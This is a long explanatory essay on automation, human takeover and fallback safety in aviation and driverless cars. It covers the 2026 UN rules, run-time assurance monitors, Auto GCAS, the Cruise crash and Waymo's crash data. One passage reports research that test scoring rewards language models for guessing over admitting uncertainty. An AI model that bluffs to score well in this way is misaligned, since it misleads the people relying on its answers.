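Less intelligent automation would leave people doing enough of the task to know its state, while more intelligent automation would either handle an abnormality or alert people to it in time.

Norman took his evidence from aviation. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was badly damaged.

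The US National Transportation Safety Board's 1986 report on the dive complicates Norman's summary. The crew knew about the engine problem and were trying to restart the engine, but they missed the falling airspeed and then the roll. The Board blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and named his reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Norman's point still holds, because the autopilot gave no clear sign of how close it was to its limit. But a warning would have had to draw the captain's attention away from the engine.

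His other automation case ended better. In a 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a captain described how, as the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling even though all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll because it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the lost weight without alerting the crew.

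Any of the three could have seen the wheel turning. When Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel, although he had read the original report.

Norman then imagined a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer flying by hand. To the captain, the flying is automatic in both cases. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably mention it, even without knowing the cause. In the fuel-leak case, the second officer's puzzled comment was enough to start the search.

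Human colleagues don't always talk, though, as one of Norman's cases shows. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer had called out that they were too low and got no reply. The captain had become incapacitated, but he rarely replied anyway and often flew low. He was also president of the airline, which discouraged the first officer, a new employee, from taking the controls. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman concluded that missing feedback puts people out of the loop, with or without automation.

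Designers leave out feedback because the automation works without it. Adding it for a known problem is easy. Norman thought any competent programmer could write an alarm for a control wheel held too far to one side. If the autopilot's correction grows by 2 per cent of its maximum every minute, an alarm at 40 per cent gives the crew half an hour before the correction reaches its limit, whereas an alarm at the maximum gives them no time.

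The next fault will be different, however, and an alarm for every imaginable fault produces something like the 137 alerts on Qantas 32. To notice a new discrepancy, a system would need a model of how the aircraft's parts affect each other. It would also have to judge what is worth mentioning, or it would become what Norman called a nagging back-seat driver. He said nobody knew how to build such a system in general. Software that can describe an odd reading in plain language is now plausible, but judging when to mention one is still difficult.

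Much of the extra intelligence Norman asked for would therefore go into keeping people informed, so his argument only partly supports critics who want a system that can reach safety without human help.

In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) welcomed full automation of cars but called the partial stages dangerous, because a driver might have one or two seconds to react where a pilot has minutes. Until full automation arrives, he wanted drivers to keep choosing where to turn and how fast to go while the machine handles the precise steering and braking. He predicted that partial automation would reduce the number of accidents but that the remaining ones would tend to be large, with many vehicles involved. He gave no figures for this prediction.

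### Does poor human takeover prove that the system must be intelligent?

The fact that people can't take over reliably doesn't by itself show that a system must be intelligent enough to save itself. It must also be true that the system gets into trouble its designers can't rule out, that someone or something then has to act with skill, and that a company intends to use the system anyway. Designers can make any of these premises false.

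At lower speeds, a simple response is good enough. The table is for a hypothetical car whose sensors detect objects up to 100 metres ahead and which brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Time to cover 100 metres | Braking distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 130 km/h | 2.8 s | 163 m |
| 50 km/h | 7.2 s | 24 m |
| 20 km/h | 18 s | 4 m |

A shuttle at 20 km/h can stop for any solid object in its path without identifying it. At 130 km/h the same vehicle can't stop within the range of its sensors, so it needs longer-range sensors and has to predict what other road users will do. People also have less time to help at the higher speed, and a collision involves about 42 times as much energy.

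Narrowing the domain has a similar effect. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues observe in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that even a thermostat seems autonomous, because its task is so limited. The same thermostat would be inadequate as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. The intelligence a system needs depends on its operating conditions, which a company can choose. But the system must then detect when it is leaving those conditions, unless a fence or dedicated track keeps it within them.

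Engineers can also reduce what the machine may do on its own. Bradshaw and colleagues divide autonomy into *self-sufficiency*, a machine's capability to take care of itself, and *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. Giving a machine a lot of freedom when it has little capability is dangerous, and they call this over-trust. Giving a capable machine too little freedom wastes its capability. NASA had a large team of engineers direct its early Mars rovers in detail because a mistake would have been so costly. Waymo was cautious in the same way, on a smaller scale, when it required its cars to sometimes get human confirmation before crossing a junction where the traffic lights were out. This rule helped to block San Francisco's streets.

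Reducing a machine's autonomy doesn't automatically improve safety, though. A Level 2 car leaves responsibility with the driver but gives them almost nothing to do except watch. Reducing autonomy helps when it gives the person an active job, such as flying the approach by hand, or lets the machine wait safely for an answer.

The last option is not to deploy the system, which Bainbridge recommended where nothing else would work. If the system would have been safer than the people who do the job today, not deploying it gives up that added safety.

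The critics' inference is therefore strongest where danger develops within seconds, no simple action is safe, and tighter limits would defeat the purpose of the system. A car that lets its driver read on the motorway comes close to meeting all three conditions. Even that car needs backup brakes, steering and power as well as intelligence, because excellent software can't stop a car whose only brake circuit has failed.

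### Does more automation mean less human control?

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, placed automation and human control on separate axes. He rejected the assumption behind the argument so far, that a machine gains autonomy at a person's expense. A modern digital camera is high on both axes. It sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can change the settings. An airbag rightly has high automation and low human control, because nobody could decide in time. Playing the piano involves low automation and high human control.

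Shneiderman's scheme helps designers see that a capable machine can still leave its user with influence. It fits Norman's proposal for drivers who give high-level directions. But being able to set a system's goals is different from being able to rescue it when it fails. If the automation fails, a driver who has only been choosing turnings may have to steer around a lorry, which is more dangerous than a photographer losing a picture because autofocus failed.

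In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Missy Cummings divided work between people and machines according to how much uncertainty it involves. She adapted Jens Rasmussen's scheme of skills, rules and knowledge, adding expertise at the top. Holding a lane is a skill, and giving way at a junction mostly means following a rule. Passing unmarked roadworks takes knowledge of what the workers are trying to do, and the Qantas 32 crew needed expertise. Automation suits skills best, provided that its sensors are reliable, and people become more valuable as uncertainty grows.

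A task can move up this scale within minutes. Lane keeping is routine on a dry road but needs guesswork when snow hides the markings. By Cummings's reasoning, the person should then do more, but in a fast-moving car they would have to take over at short notice in difficult conditions. Her division works best when the uncertain decision can wait, as when a robotaxi has stopped safely and a remote assistant works out how to pass a road closure. The boundary between human and machine tasks has also moved since 2014, because robotaxis now handle many situations that would once have seemed to need a person's knowledge.

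### What "intelligent enough" consists of

A system can be very good at its task and very bad at signalling when it can't handle a situation, so a single scale of intelligence isn't much use to a designer. Five abilities cover most of what critics seem to want.

An autonomous system must recognise its own limits. If heavy rain is outside a car's operational design domain, the car must detect when rain is too heavy. The system's own behaviour can also reveal a problem. In Tempe, for example, Uber's engineers could have made the car slow down when its software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

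To reach a minimal risk condition unaided, a car with a blocked camera might use its remaining sensors to drive to the hard shoulder. Braking to a halt in the lane takes much less skill but leaves an obstacle in traffic.

An autonomous system should report trouble early. For example, an autopilot that has to correct more and more as fuel leaks away should alert the crew before it reaches the limit of what it can correct. The alert is useful only if someone can act on it.

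The system must be able to judge whether the person can take over, because a car should not hand control to someone who is asleep. This ability is unnecessary in driverless vehicles with nobody to take over.

**The system must handle the full range of hazards in its domain.** A system that works only on motorways will still meet lost cargo, animals, a driver going the wrong way and people walking from a broken-down car. Experts preparing the UN's new rules on automated driving considered a proposal to include animals among "other road users", and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

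Weakness in one ability can cancel strength in another. Suppose a car recognises 95 per cent of the situations it can't handle, and reaches safety in 99 per cent of those it recognises. It then fails to reach safety in about 6 per cent:

1 − 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.06

Improving recognition to 99 per cent, with the original safe stop, leaves failures in 2 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent if only the safe stop is improved, to 99.9 per cent. Better recognition helps more because a fallback manoeuvre has no effect if the car never starts it.

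Robin Murphy and David Woods make the handover central to *Beyond Asimov* (2009), which proposes replacements for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Their third law requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as that protection allows a smooth transfer of control to others. A drone that loses its radio link, for instance, should hover or fly home, which gives its pilot time to regain control of a working aircraft. A machine that resists a competent person, as MCAS in effect did, breaks this law.

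Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues later went further, arguing that if a person and a machine share a task closely enough, the idea of a handoff hardly makes sense, because the person never left. They compare a machine that can't share work this way to a colleague who does excellent work alone but can't coordinate it with anyone. They argue from experience and don't measure how much safer shared work is.

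### What happens to the credit for the driver?

Ordinary car engineering already relies on human takeover. Under the international standard ISO 26262, engineers decide how carefully to guard against an electronic fault by rating how serious the resulting harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily a driver could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Faults with little risk need no level.

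For a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation, the standard works like this:

| Drivers who could avoid the harm | Controllability class | Integrity level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% or more | C1 | B |
| 90% to 99% | C2 | C |
| Fewer than 90% | C3 | D |

Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner pointed out in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) that this credit no longer applies when a car has no driver. Engineers then have to treat the fault as uncontrollable. A component that needed level B in an ordinary car may need level D in a driverless one, even though the component and the fault are the same.

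When a car keeps a human fallback, it is hard to decide how much credit that person deserves. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 72 per cent of drivers avoided a crash, well short of the 90 per cent needed for any credit in the table. The comparison is rough, because the standard concerns electronic faults and the experiment used automation that didn't respond to the object. Still, a manufacturer would need good evidence before claiming that nine in ten of its out-of-the-loop drivers could avoid a crash.

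Drivers also handle situations in which no part of the car has failed. They slow down because a street "feels wrong", or wave another car through a gap. An automated system without a driver has to handle these situations too, and a safety analysis that covers only broken parts will miss them.

### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports two votes on identical sets of rules, because the countries belong to two different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for this. The rules don't cover assisted driving, so they don't apply to Level 2 systems.

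Neither set was binding on carmakers straight away. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to the draft, numbered Regulation 185. The draft takes effect unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62 countries) object. The version under the 1998 agreement has no direct legal effect until a country writes it into its own law, as NewlyPossible.org's *Automated Driving Roles* explains.

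The system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the January draft of the regulation, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In a Level 3 car, the system therefore has to match an attentive driver, even though the person who backs it up may be watching a film.

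**The fallback.** The rules separate features that need a *fallback user*, a person who must resume control on request, from features that don't. They label these ADSF-1 and ADSF-2. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an explanation by a vehicle-security company, sets out the duties:

| | With a fallback user (ADSF-1) | Without one (ADSF-2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before handing over | The system checks that the person is ready | No handover to a fallback user |
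| If the system can't continue | It asks the person to take over | It handles the fallback itself |
| If nobody is available or responds | It brings the vehicle to a *mitigated risk condition* | Not applicable |

The rules use "mitigated risk condition" for what SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition". "Mitigated" more accurately describes the risk when a car has stopped in a live lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the newer wording in one of the tables.

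The UN rules require an automatic stop even where there is a fallback user, as Regulation 157 already does for automated lane keeping, so the person is no longer the last resort. On this point, the regulators have accepted the critics' demand. The standard the stop must meet is less settled. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International objected in April to draft guidance suggesting that features without a fallback user could be held to a lower standard. SAE wanted the text to say that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to obey traffic rules while stopping and to stop in a safe location.

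The system can misjudge whether a person is ready to take over if its criteria are inadequate. The May proposal includes a test of whether the person is looking at the part of the scene that matters for driving, but the drivers who crashed on the test track would have passed it.

A manufacturer must submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. For example, to support the claim that a car won't hit a stationary vehicle on an unlit motorway, the manufacturer might argue that the car's sensors detect such vehicles at 250 metres, that the car can stop in less than that distance, and that it slows down when rain reduces the sensors' range. Each step needs evidence from simulations, test tracks or public roads, and a gap in any step undermines the claim.

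GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told the forum the rules depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail tests. This avoids the familiar problem of companies building cars to pass fixed tests. It also lets regulators make a company that relies on a fallback user argue that this person will succeed, a step Alexander and colleagues thought engineers were skipping. But the rules set no single performance figure, as Sidley notes, so two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

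The rules also limit one kind of intelligence, the ability to learn. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they are based on the assumption that a car's software won't learn on the road in ways that change how it drives. Such learning might improve the car's driving, but the safety case would no longer describe how the car behaves.

### Can a system recognise what it can't handle?

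To stop or ask for help when it should, a system must detect that it is in trouble. Some problems are easy to detect, such as a dead sensor or a speed or location outside the system's limits. It is harder to recognize a scene unlike anything in the system's training data, a task researchers call *out-of-distribution detection*. A typical detector scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

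A model trained on normal images can fail to flag unfamiliar ones as improbable. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

Later results were much better, and broad training evidently helped. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a large image model already trained on millions of other pictures. On one difficult pair of image collections, the chance that the detector rated a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one rose from about 85 to 96 per cent.

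Larger models and more data may not fix the underlying fault in how systems detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined the common methods that rely on a classifier's uncertainty or its internal features. A program that separates cats from dogs can be unsure about an ordinary dog, yet confident that an aeroplane is a cat if the picture contains the features it uses to tell the two animals apart, because uncertainty between known categories is different from unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues found that this problem remained with larger models and more data.

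Even a good detector of unfamiliar scenes can raise mostly false alarms, because such scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones. In 10,000 scenes it raises about 500 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 530 is correct. A car that stopped for each alarm would be useless, and a driver who had to respond to each would soon ignore them. With a higher threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scenes.

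A system can avoid part of this problem by checking something simpler than whether a situation is familiar. A car doesn't have to identify a sofa on the motorway if its laser sensor detects a solid object in the lane. It can also compare readings from two sensors, or compare its recent predictions with what happened. These checks resemble the autopilot that reports unusual corrections, and they catch many surprises that the system doesn't understand. They help much less when the car identifies every object correctly but misinterprets the situation, as when it passes a stopped school bus.

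For AI agents, the reluctance to admit ignorance may come partly from how companies test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero. A model that guesses therefore scores at least as well as one that admits uncertainty. They propose taking marks off for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 9, a model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

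*p* − 9(1 − *p*)

points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. Below that, it does better to say it doesn't know. The same rule could encourage an agent to stop and ask, provided that its estimate of *p* is accurate, which is least certain on an unfamiliar task.

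## How have systems fared that can reach safety on their own?

Even when a car's software can't recognise that a scene is unfamiliar, a much simpler program may be able to work out whether the car could still stop in time. Engineers apply this idea in *run-time assurance*, a design in which a complex controller normally operates the system and a simple, verified one takes over while the system can still be kept safe. In the *Simplex architecture*, a form of this design, a switch gives full control to one or the other. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates Simplex to about 20 years earlier.

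### How a simple controller can protect a complex one

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with three parts. The *primary controller* performs the task and may be a neural network or even a person. The *backup controller* does something much simpler, such as braking to a halt. A *monitor* continually checks the state of the system and selects which controller is in control.

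The monitor must switch to the backup controller while that controller can still prevent a crash. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Its state is *recoverable* only if the backup controller, starting now, would stop it before the wall. At each time step, the monitor in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) predicts the state that the primary controller's next command would lead to. It lets the command through only if that state is recoverable, and otherwise uses the backup controller's command.

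Take a car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. The distance it needs to stop is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43.3 metres

Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, so the car covers 2 metres between checks. With an obstacle 46 metres ahead, the car will be 44 metres away at the next check and can still stop, so the primary controller keeps control. At 44 metres, waiting for the next check would leave only 42 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the monitor starts braking. The car stops about 70 centimetres short of the obstacle.

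This calculation doesn't depend on why the primary controller kept driving, whether it mistook the obstacle for a shadow or had a bug that a programmer introduced the day before. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism doesn't become harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again each time they change the primary controller. Engineers still want some confidence in the primary controller.

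However, the guarantee fails if the monitor relies on incorrect information. On a wet road, the brakes might manage only 3 metres per second squared, and the car would need about 77 metres to stop. If it began braking 44 metres from the obstacle, it would hit it at 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. Engineers could design the monitor for wet roads, but then the car would brake unnecessarily on dry ones. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce such excess caution in mobile robots by calculating the recoverable region for the current conditions while the robot is moving.

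### Why reliability matters more than intelligence here

Suppose that the primary controller gets into danger once in 1,000 hours, and that the backup fails to rescue it once in 10,000 such emergencies. The combined failure rate is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million hours

By a common rule of thumb, it takes about 3*N* trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in *N*. Showing the combined rate directly would take 30 million hours of driving. Testing the parts separately would take roughly 3,000 hours for the primary controller and 30,000 staged emergencies for the backup. Engineers could simulate many of those emergencies.

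The multiplication is valid only if the backup doesn't fail for the same reason as the primary controller. If both rely on one camera, and that camera misses the obstacle in one emergency out of 100, the car fails at least once in 100,000 hours, however well the backup brakes. A second, independent sensor would help far more than more intelligent braking software.

The backup also needs a safe state to reach. Stopping usually works for a car, but not for an aeroplane in flight. Hobbs and colleagues mention safe circling paths for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft, which the backup can hold until somebody decides what to do next.

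### The fighter jet that pulls up by itself

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student could not respond to the cockpit warning to pull up or to an instructor in another aircraft, who shouted over the radio three times. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

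In Auto GCAS, the person is the primary controller and the machine is the fallback, which reverses the usual arrangement. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16 version has a single manoeuvre, rolling to wings level and pulling up at 5 g. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this manoeuvre, and takes control if that path touches a safety margin around the terrain on its stored map. It gives control back once the aircraft will clear the ground. It doesn't have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target.

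The designers wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would have done so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the developers decided that an activation would not annoy pilots if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the manoeuvre could work. The student's jet was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would drop about 1,400 feet in that time. Asking a person to take over would be pointless with so little time left.

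Surprisingly, preventing collisions comes last in the system's order of priorities:

1. Do no harm. For example, Auto GCAS must not act during aerial refuelling or when equipment it depends on has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it.
2. Do not interfere. It must not act during landings, and the pilot can switch it off or choose a smaller safety margin for low flying.
3. Prevent collisions.

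The order of priorities makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. The first priority also addresses two faults of the original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on one sensor at a time and kept acting when pilots pulled back on the control column.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves, with 13 pilots rescued. Both organisations helped develop the system, so these aren't independent assessments. Counting a save also requires judging what would otherwise have happened, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. The system records each activation, whereas most rescues by airline pilots leave no record. A full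 evaluation would also need to count the crashes it failed to prevent and any that happened after a pilot switched it off.

Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. A single manoeuvre can prevent so many because terrain doesn't move and climbing is nearly always safe.

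### Autoland's first emergency

Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, has a more complicated job. It has to choose an airport, fly there, land and stop. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, this happened at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated automatically. The pilots were conscious but chose to leave Autoland on and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. It landed the aircraft near Denver, and nobody was hurt. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025)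 quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration as saying that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

The landing shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test, even in an old aircraft. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft was built in 1984 and that a workshop added Autoland in February 2025. But the pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves, so we can't count this as two lives saved. One success is also weak evidence about reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of the same result.

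Autoland also avoided the problem of detecting an incapacitated pilot, which EASA considers unresolved. Cabin pressure is easy to measure, and a dangerous loss of it justifies acting whether or not the pilots are awake. A pilot's stroke in a normally pressurised cabin is harder to detect, unless a passenger is there to press the button.

### The Cruise collision

Simple fallbacks work well when the safe action is always the same, but pulling over is not always safe. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

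Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Philip Koopman examined their findings in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The table combines his account with Cruise's recall notice of November 2023.

| Moment | What the software registered or inferred | What it missed |
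| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first collision | A pedestrian in the next lane | The other car was about to hit her |
| After the first collision | It lost track of her and stopped taking her into account | She was now in the robotaxi's path |
| When the robotaxi hit her | A collision from the side | It had run over a person |
| While pulling over | A routine move out of traffic | She was under the car, with her legs partly in view of a camera |

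The robotaxi was able to pull over, which is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition. But the decision to pull over relied on the driving software's mistaken interpretation of the scene, so the fallback failed along with the system it was supposed to back up.

A more intelligent system would have kept track of the woman or recognised her legs. A simple rule would also have prevented the dragging. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for a remote person to confirm that it is safe to move. Remote assistance suits this situation because the car is already stationary and a delay of a minute does little harm. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. In its recall, Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where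 they were after a similar collision.

A rule to stay put can also cause harm. During San Francisco's blackout, cars that stayed put blocked ambulances and fire engines. Whether a car should stop, stay or move away depends on what is around and underneath it, so its fallback needs much better perception than a fighter's pull-up manoeuvre.

Koopman also criticizes what the robotaxi did before the second movement. He thinks it had several ways to avoid hitting the woman, such as responding to the danger she was in before the other car struck her.

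The people responsible for the car also failed. Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to discover it for itself early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer the information to regulators. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

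### Waymo's crash record

A single collision can reveal a design fault but can't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo has the largest record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes its rates of several kinds of crash, regardless of fault, next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

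| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The published figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, when the benchmark predicts 58. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 per cent. For injuries of any severity, the figures imply about 183 crashes instead of 1,024, and the interval for the reduction is narrower, at roughly 79 to 85 per cent. These intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's crashes, and assume that the benchmark is right.

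The difference varies a great deal by type of crash.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from benchmark | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |

The reduction is smallest for crashes in which Waymo's cars are hit from behind, probably largely because Waymo can't control the driver behind. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

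*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same imbalance across all the companies that report to the US road safety regulator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Abrupt braking by driverless cars is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because IIHS found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind less often. If it were, the ratio would make driverless cars look safer than they are.

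The IIHS study is also the best check on Waymo's own numbers. Its researchers read company reports of 736 crashes and judged that 22 per cent were serious enough for a human driver to have reported them to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. With 64 crashes, chance alone gives that reduction a range of roughly 60 to 76 per cent. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81 per cent, which is almost exactly what Waymo reports.

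Waymo's crash rate was only 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, Collision Repair Mag reports. The Austin figure means very little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would, on average, have about two crashes over that distance.

### Is the benchmark fair?

The average driver is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver that the UN rules require. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 per cent lower than theirs.

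Waymo's advantage could also be smaller against newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

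The injury benchmark is also adjusted upward, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without the adjustment, human drivers would have about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks are not adjusted this way.

A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to be injured, which can make its crashes look less severe. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explained about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injured someone. That figure concerns injuries per crash, so it doesn't explain away 42 per cent of Waymo's lower crash rate. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag figures show a similar reduction. This is a good answer, although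 the airbag comparison is also uncertain.

None of these objections comes close to explaining the whole gap. On the streets where Waymo operates, its cars very probably injure people much less often than human drivers do.

### Highways, deaths and human help

The comparisons cover only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles to compare yet. The cities where it operates also get little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Results from a sunny city can't establish how the cars would do on an icy motorway, where stopping takes longer and a stationary car is more dangerous.

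Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths. Suppose that human-driven cars are involved in one fatal crash every 100 million miles, which is a round number for illustration. Over 271.3 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect 2.7 fatal crashes, and would have none with a probability of

e^−2.7 ≈ 0.067

So even a perfect record over this distance would not meet the usual 95 per cent standard of evidence. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but a rare software fault could still cause a crash unlike any recorded so far.

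The cars also still receive remote assistance from people, which Waymo calls part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. The crash rates therefore reflect both the car and its human support, and nobody outside the company can work out what the rates would be without that support. The rates also exclude harm that involves no collision, such as an ambulance delayed by a stopped car.

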